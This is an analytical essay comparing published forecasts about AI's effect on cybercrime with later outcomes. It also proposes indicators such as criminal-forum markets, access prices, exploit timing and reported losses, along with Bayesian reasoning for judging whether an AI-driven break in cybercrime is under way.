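Several published forecasts about AI and cybercrime are now old enough to compare with what happened. The comparison gives some idea of which changes experts predict and which they miss.

### The NCSC's forecasts

Britain's NCSC has made two forecasts with end dates. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the period to 2025. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. Both use a British intelligence scale on which "almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" 80% to 90%, "likely" 55% to 75% and "unlikely" 25% to 35%.

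| Forecast | Made in | Probability | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | 2024 | Almost certain | Attacks rose, but AI's part is unclear |
| Attackers mostly improve existing methods | 2024 | None given | Correct |
| Only attackers with expertise, money and good training data make advanced use of AI | 2024 | Highly likely | Partly wrong |
| AI adds to the ransomware threat | 2024 | Likely | Unclear: more victims listed, no more money paid |
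| Attackers exploit newly published flaws even sooner | 2025 | Almost certain | Depends on the measure |
| Skilled criminals offer AI hacking tools as a service | 2025 | Highly likely | Broadly correct, though ARTEX was free |
| Fully automated advanced attacks | 2025 | Unlikely | Achieved in tests, no known criminal case |

Kaye, in *UK faces surge in major cyber attacks, NCSC warns*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to September 2025, up from 89 the year before. At a growth rate of 20% a year, that rise would have taken about four and a half years. But there is little sign that AI caused it. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, explains that Mandiant, Google's business for investigating break-ins, does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Most intrusions still came from ordinary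 human and organisational failures.

The NCSC's forecast was also almost impossible to disprove, because the NCSC wrote that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would itself indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. By that reasoning, the 204 incidents would count as confirming the forecast whatever caused them. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024) reported that criminals were already using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks.

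The NCSC's clearest mistake was to expect, in 2024, that the need for good training data would keep holding attackers back. The extortionist who used Claude Code in 2025 relied on a commercial product. By May 2025 the NCSC expected most groups to use or adapt commercial and open models. It also expected skilled criminals to exploit AI tools made for penetration testing, which is close to what happened with ARTEX more than a year later.

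The forecast about automation runs until 2027. OpenAI's models have taken over AISI's hardest simulated network without help, but in the known criminal cases a person still chose the targets and supervised the attack. One fully automated attack wouldn't show that the forecast was badly judged, because "unlikely" still allows about a one-in-three chance. In a lecture described in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the agency's chief executive said that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. The 2028 forecast is mostly about hostile states, which the agency believes were behind about three quarters of recent incidents affecting that infrastructure.

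### Tournaments, surveys and a risk model

*Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for such a disaster before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave it about a 1% chance, and it didn't happen. This is only weak evidence of skill, because someone who had said 20% would also have expected a "no". The outcome favours the 1% forecast by a ratio of just 0.99 to 0.80.

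Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters did worse on AI's hacking ability, underestimating how much models would improve that year on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Some apparently hadn't extended the existing trend, and many thought developers would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

The most useful forecast for crime comes from a panel of AI experts surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026, before ARTEX appeared. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their median forecasts of the losses that Americans will report to the FBI under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The last row of the table assumes that growth continues as it did from 2022 to 2025.

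| Reported losses ($ billion) | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 | Growth per year from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 25 | 35 | 46 | 14% |
| Rapid AI progress | 31 | 50 | 70 | 22% |
| Earlier growth continues | 26 | 42 | 86 | 27% |

Even with rapid AI progress, the experts' median forecast is always less than a year ahead of the earlier trend, and by 2031 it is below it. They expected rapid progress to raise losses by about half compared with slow progress, but not to cause a sudden jump. However, the median forecast for each year would barely reflect a jump even if every expert thought it had a 10% chance of happening that year. In the rapid scenario, they gave a one-in-four chance of losses of at least $93 billion in 2031, which is only slightly above the earlier trend.

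Some results of the risk model by Murray and colleagues can be compared with later events, although the model was not meant as a forecast. In the model, AI added most to phishing by amateurs. In ransomware, it increased the number of attackers going after small firms but hardly changed the number going after large ones. The FortiGate attackers of early 2026 fit this pattern, as they gave up on well-defended networks. Language models supplied many of the estimates, and their reasoning also suggested narrow bottlenecks. By that reasoning, AI couldn't yet help much with the sophisticated exploits needed against large infrastructure, but would once it could solve the hardest test tasks.

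### Why total damage is a poor alarm

The obvious indicator would be the world's total losses from cybercrime. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) compares 27 estimates, which range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. Its own estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That figure covers stolen money, response costs and defence spending, and includes attacks by states.

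The researchers conclude that nobody could detect a gradual effect of AI in such a figure. For example, their calculation for businesses starts from a British survey that asked firms what their worst incident of the year cost. To get the cost of all incidents, they multiply by three, which they describe as a subjective judgement. If the right number were 3.6, the estimate would rise by 20%, as much as if crime had grown by a fifth. Repeating the same calculation every year would reduce this problem, but one very large company in the sample could still change the result.

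A fixed damage threshold doesn't distinguish a sudden jump from ordinary growth either. Some AI developers have treated $100 billion in extra damage as catastrophic. If the true total is $500 billion and normally grows by 20% a year, an ordinary year adds $100 billion.

### Early signs in criminal markets

An early sign of change would be a market on criminal forums for AI that runs the routine parts of a crime, like the trade that grew up around the Zeus malware. Hughes and colleagues had found almost no such market by July 2026. Subscription renewals would be better evidence than advertisements, because people seldom keep paying for something useless.

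Benoît Dupont told Help Net Security that another measure could be the share of malicious products and services whose sellers claim to use AI. Sellers are unlikely to hide their use of AI, because it helps them compete. For the same reason they may claim it falsely, and Dupont notes that advertising AI is not the same as adopting it. A share is still better than a count of posts such as Halcyon's, which rose 39-fold, because a share doesn't rise just because sellers advertise more of everything. Counting sellers instead of posts would also stop one automated shop from dominating the result.

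Falling prices for skilled services could be a sign that AI is replacing specialists. The price of access to companies' networks, for example, has fallen sharply since 2023. Prices also fall when demand weakens, but sales should then fall too. If AI has made a service cheaper to provide, sales should rise as the price falls.

### How quickly attackers exploit new flaws

If AI helps attackers turn newly published flaws into working exploits, the time between publication and exploit should shrink. Published measures of that time differ, and only some show attackers getting faster.

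| Measure | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of exploited flaws that attackers used by the day of publication (VulnCheck) | 28.9% in 2025 | 23.4% in the first half of 2026 |
| Median time from publication to evidence of exploitation (VulnCheck) | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| Median time until CISA lists a flaw as exploited (Rapid7) | 8.5 days | 5 days |
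| Average time to exploit (Google) | 63 days in 2018 | −7 days in 2025 |

Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) provides the figures from the security company VulnCheck. The other figures come from Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (for 2018 data), and Kutscher (for 2025 data).

Google's average is negative because attackers exploit some flaws before a patch exists, and a few very early attacks can lower it a lot. If attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch, another 5 days after and a third 34 days after, the average is −7 days, even though two of the three attacks came after the patch. So the average partly reflects how often attackers find flaws first, which takes a different skill from building an exploit quickly.

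VulnCheck's share of flaws attacked before disclosure rose from 24% in 2024 to almost 30% in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*. It then fell below its 2024 level in the first half of 2026. The rise looked alarming a year ago, but Garrity told the magazine that some of these flaws had already appeared in a public advisory and received their official catalogue number only after the attack. Delays in numbering flaws can therefore make attackers look faster than they are.

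The median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation can fall when more flaws are published, even if attackers get no faster. Suppose attackers exploit some flaws after one month and an equal number after seven. If twice as many flaws are published this half-year, the one-month group doubles at once, while the seven-month group still comes from the smaller earlier batch. One-month-old flaws then make up two thirds of those exploited instead of half. This matters in 2026 because the number of published flaws rose by 45% in half a year.

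Counting how many flaws attackers exploit soon after publication avoids some of these problems. Garrity found that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, close to his figures of 194 and 196 for the two years before. The flood of new flaws hadn't yet led to more quick attacks. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws listed as found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. But the list covers only flaws that people reported so that others could fix them, and criminals who find a flaw with AI have no reason to report it.

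Attacks may also become much faster for reasons unrelated to AI. According to Kutscher, the median time between one group breaking into a network and handing it over to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the second group can start work immediately.

### Signs in attacks and losses

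One indicator is how many victims a few people in one group can negotiate with and collect from in the same month. A change in this number would show whether AI has removed the bottleneck that Lyne and MacColl describe. Cl0p's experience in 2023 suggests that this is the number that matters, rather than how many victims a group can reach. Gangs' websites don't show it, but seized servers, leaked chats and negotiators' records might.

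If an AI agent carried out extortion with no human intervention between choosing the target and receiving the payment, that would be stronger evidence of a sudden change. Investigators would need the agent's logs to confirm that nobody intervened. A single confirmed case could still be a stunt or a lucky run, but several cases by different groups would suggest that others can copy the method.

Losses measure the harm to victims, but the figures arrive late. The FBI published its 2025 figures in April 2026, so fraud from autumn 2026 will probably appear in its statistics around April 2027. Insurers see claims earlier, but premiums are a poor substitute for claims because they can rise even if criminals achieve nothing new. Insurance Journal's *Forrester* (2025), for example, reports a forecast that premiums would rise by 15% in 2026, partly because companies that adopt AI have more to protect.

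The thresholds in the next table are rough judgements. For access prices and recorded fraud, the threshold is a change in one year as large as the earlier trend would produce in three. That would put either measure two years ahead of its trend, about as far ahead as ransom payments were in 2020.

| Indicator | Source | Latest value | Threshold for alarm | Likeliest false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
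| Forum market for AI automation | CrimeBB | Hardly any by July 2026 | Several sellers with customers who renew | Scams and fake reviews |
| Share of criminal listings that claim AI | Dupont's proposal, for forums and Telegram | No measured share | Half of all sellers, for two quarters in a row | Old tools with an AI label |
| Price of access to a company's network | Darkweb IQ | $439 in early 2026 | Below $135 in early 2027, with sales rising | Access of poorer quality |
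| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication | VulnCheck | About 200 in half a year | 400 in half a year | More companies reporting exploitation |
| Victims handled at once by one group | Negotiators, seized servers | At least 17 over one AI-run campaign in 2025 | A few people collecting from 100 victims in a month | Old or copied victims on a gang's website |
| Extortion with no human between target and payment | Investigators with the agent's logs | No known case | Three cases by different groups in a year | A hidden operator |
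| Insured losses | Insurers' claims | Only a forecast for premiums, up 15% in 2026 | Claims per insured company double in a year | One failure at a widely used supplier |
| Recorded fraud | FBI | $20.9 billion in 2025 | $42 billion in 2026 | One huge case, or more victims reporting |

Most of these values predate the agencies' warnings of autumn 2026, so they can't show whether that rise began a lasting change. Some of the false alarms have happened before. For example, VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws grew from 2024 partly because companies that monitor WordPress, a program for running websites, began cataloguing many more flaws in its add-ons.

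### Why "AI-enabled" shares mislead

None of the thresholds uses the share of crimes that victims or security companies call AI-enabled. Published shares range from the FBI's 2.2% of complaints to 84% in the Semperis survey of ransomware victims. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) cites a survey in which 50% of respondents at critical infrastructure organisations said they had already faced an "AI-powered attack", a label as vague as "AI-based" in the Semperis survey.

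Much criminal use of AI is also invisible. Investigators can detect malicious programs that contact a language model while they run, and Mandiant has found some. They usually can't tell that a criminal used a chatbot to plan a theft or correct a letter. The share that people report depends on how often they recognise AI and how often they suspect it wrongly:

reported share = *u* × *r* + (1 − *u*) × *w*

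Here *u* is the true share of crimes that use AI, *r* is the chance that a victim of such a crime recognises its use, and *w* is the chance that a victim of an ordinary crime wrongly blames AI. The FBI's figure is consistent with a *u* of either 40% or 2%. If 40% of crimes use AI, and victims recognise 5% of those and wrongly blame AI for 0.3% of the others, the reported share is 2.2%. It is also 2.2% if 2% of crimes use AI, and victims recognise half of those and wrongly blame AI for 1.2% of the others.

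The reported share can also jump even when crime hasn't changed. In the first example, if victims learn to recognise 15% of the crimes that use AI instead of 5%, the reported share rises to 6.2%. The FBI's AI label is still new, so a large rise in its second year may reflect little more than victims and staff getting used to it.

*Global Cybercrime Damages* suggests searching malware for traces of AI-written code, which avoids relying on victims' reports. But legitimate programmers now use AI for much of their code too, and if criminals follow the same trend, the share of malware with such traces could approach 100% without criminals earning more than before.

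Many of the people who apply the label also benefit from it. Collier and Clayton (2022) described the same problem with an older label, "sophisticated", in *A "sophisticated attack"?*. A victim who calls an attack sophisticated seems less to blame for it. Police can use the word to explain why they caught nobody, or to make an arrest look more impressive. Security companies sell protection against sophisticated attacks, and attackers like the reputation. Many others use the word sincerely because they don't know how ordinary the methods are.

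After thieves stole customer data from the British internet provider TalkTalk in 2015, the company blamed very smart criminals and increasingly sophisticated attacks. The attackers were teenagers using a method that had existed since before they were born, and the regulator fined TalkTalk £400,000 for neglecting basic security. In 2020 a 17-year-old copied a gift-voucher website, bought Google adverts to draw visitors to it and took £6,000. The police and the judge both called this a sophisticated fraud.

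The share of American fraud cases that judges classed as sophisticated rose from 2.9% in 2005 to 11.7% in 2013. Collier and Clayton cite research by the legal scholar Baer, who argues that technology had made difficult methods easy and courts had gradually lowered their standard for sophistication, while fraud itself had not become generally more sophisticated. The label "AI-enabled" could spread even faster, because email programs, search engines and office software now include AI, and a criminal might use it without deciding to.

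Collier and Clayton accept that some attacks are sophisticated, and some crimes clearly depend on AI. But the label "AI-enabled" suits the same interests as "sophisticated". Black Belt News Network carried a news agency report in which Munich Re, which insures other insurers, warned that AI was making attacks "increasingly sophisticated" and costlier. The warning may be right, but Munich Re sells cover against such attacks, so it is not a neutral source.

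### How much should one sign change our minds?

Lukosiute and colleagues propose a standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists to weigh different indicators together. Such a panel would need some way of deciding how much each sign counts. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, compares how likely the sign is if a break is under way with how likely it is if there is none:

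new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign with a break / chance of the sign without one)

Suppose the panel starts with a 15% probability that a break is under way, which is odds of 15 to 85, or about 0.18. It then sees a sharp fall in the price of access, a sign that would appear 60% of the time during a break and 20% of the time otherwise. Because the sign is three times as likely during a break, the odds triple to about 0.53. The probability rises to about 35%, so a break is still less likely than not. If the panel had looked for the sign and not found it, the probability would have fallen to about 8%.

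A second sign of the same strength would raise the estimate from 35% to about 61% if it were independent of the first. Independence here means that seeing one sign would not make the other more likely, whether or not there was a break. Many of these signs aren't independent. For example, a wave of publicity about AI could increase both the share of sellers who claim to use it and the share of victims who blame it, even if crime stayed the same.

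A second sign adds less evidence when it tends to appear with the first. Suppose each sign, taken alone, still appears 60% of the time with a break and 20% without one, but once the first has appeared, the second follows 80% of the time with a break and 60% without one. The second sign then multiplies the odds of a break by only 1.33 (80/60), and the estimate rises from 35% to 41%. If the second sign always accompanied the first, it would add nothing. The FBI's and NCSC's warnings of autumn 2026 probably overlap in this way, since both agencies were watching many of the same tools.

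Watching more indicators also produces more false alarms. If each of eight independent indicators has a 20% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 83%, so we should expect an alarm even in normal times. Four or more alarms would appear only about 6% of the time without a break, compared with 83% of the time with a break. That many alarms would raise the estimated probability of a break from 15% to about 72%. Correlation between the indicators would weaken this result too, so four alarms from forums, investigators, insurers and the FBI would be more convincing than four from advertisements on Telegram.
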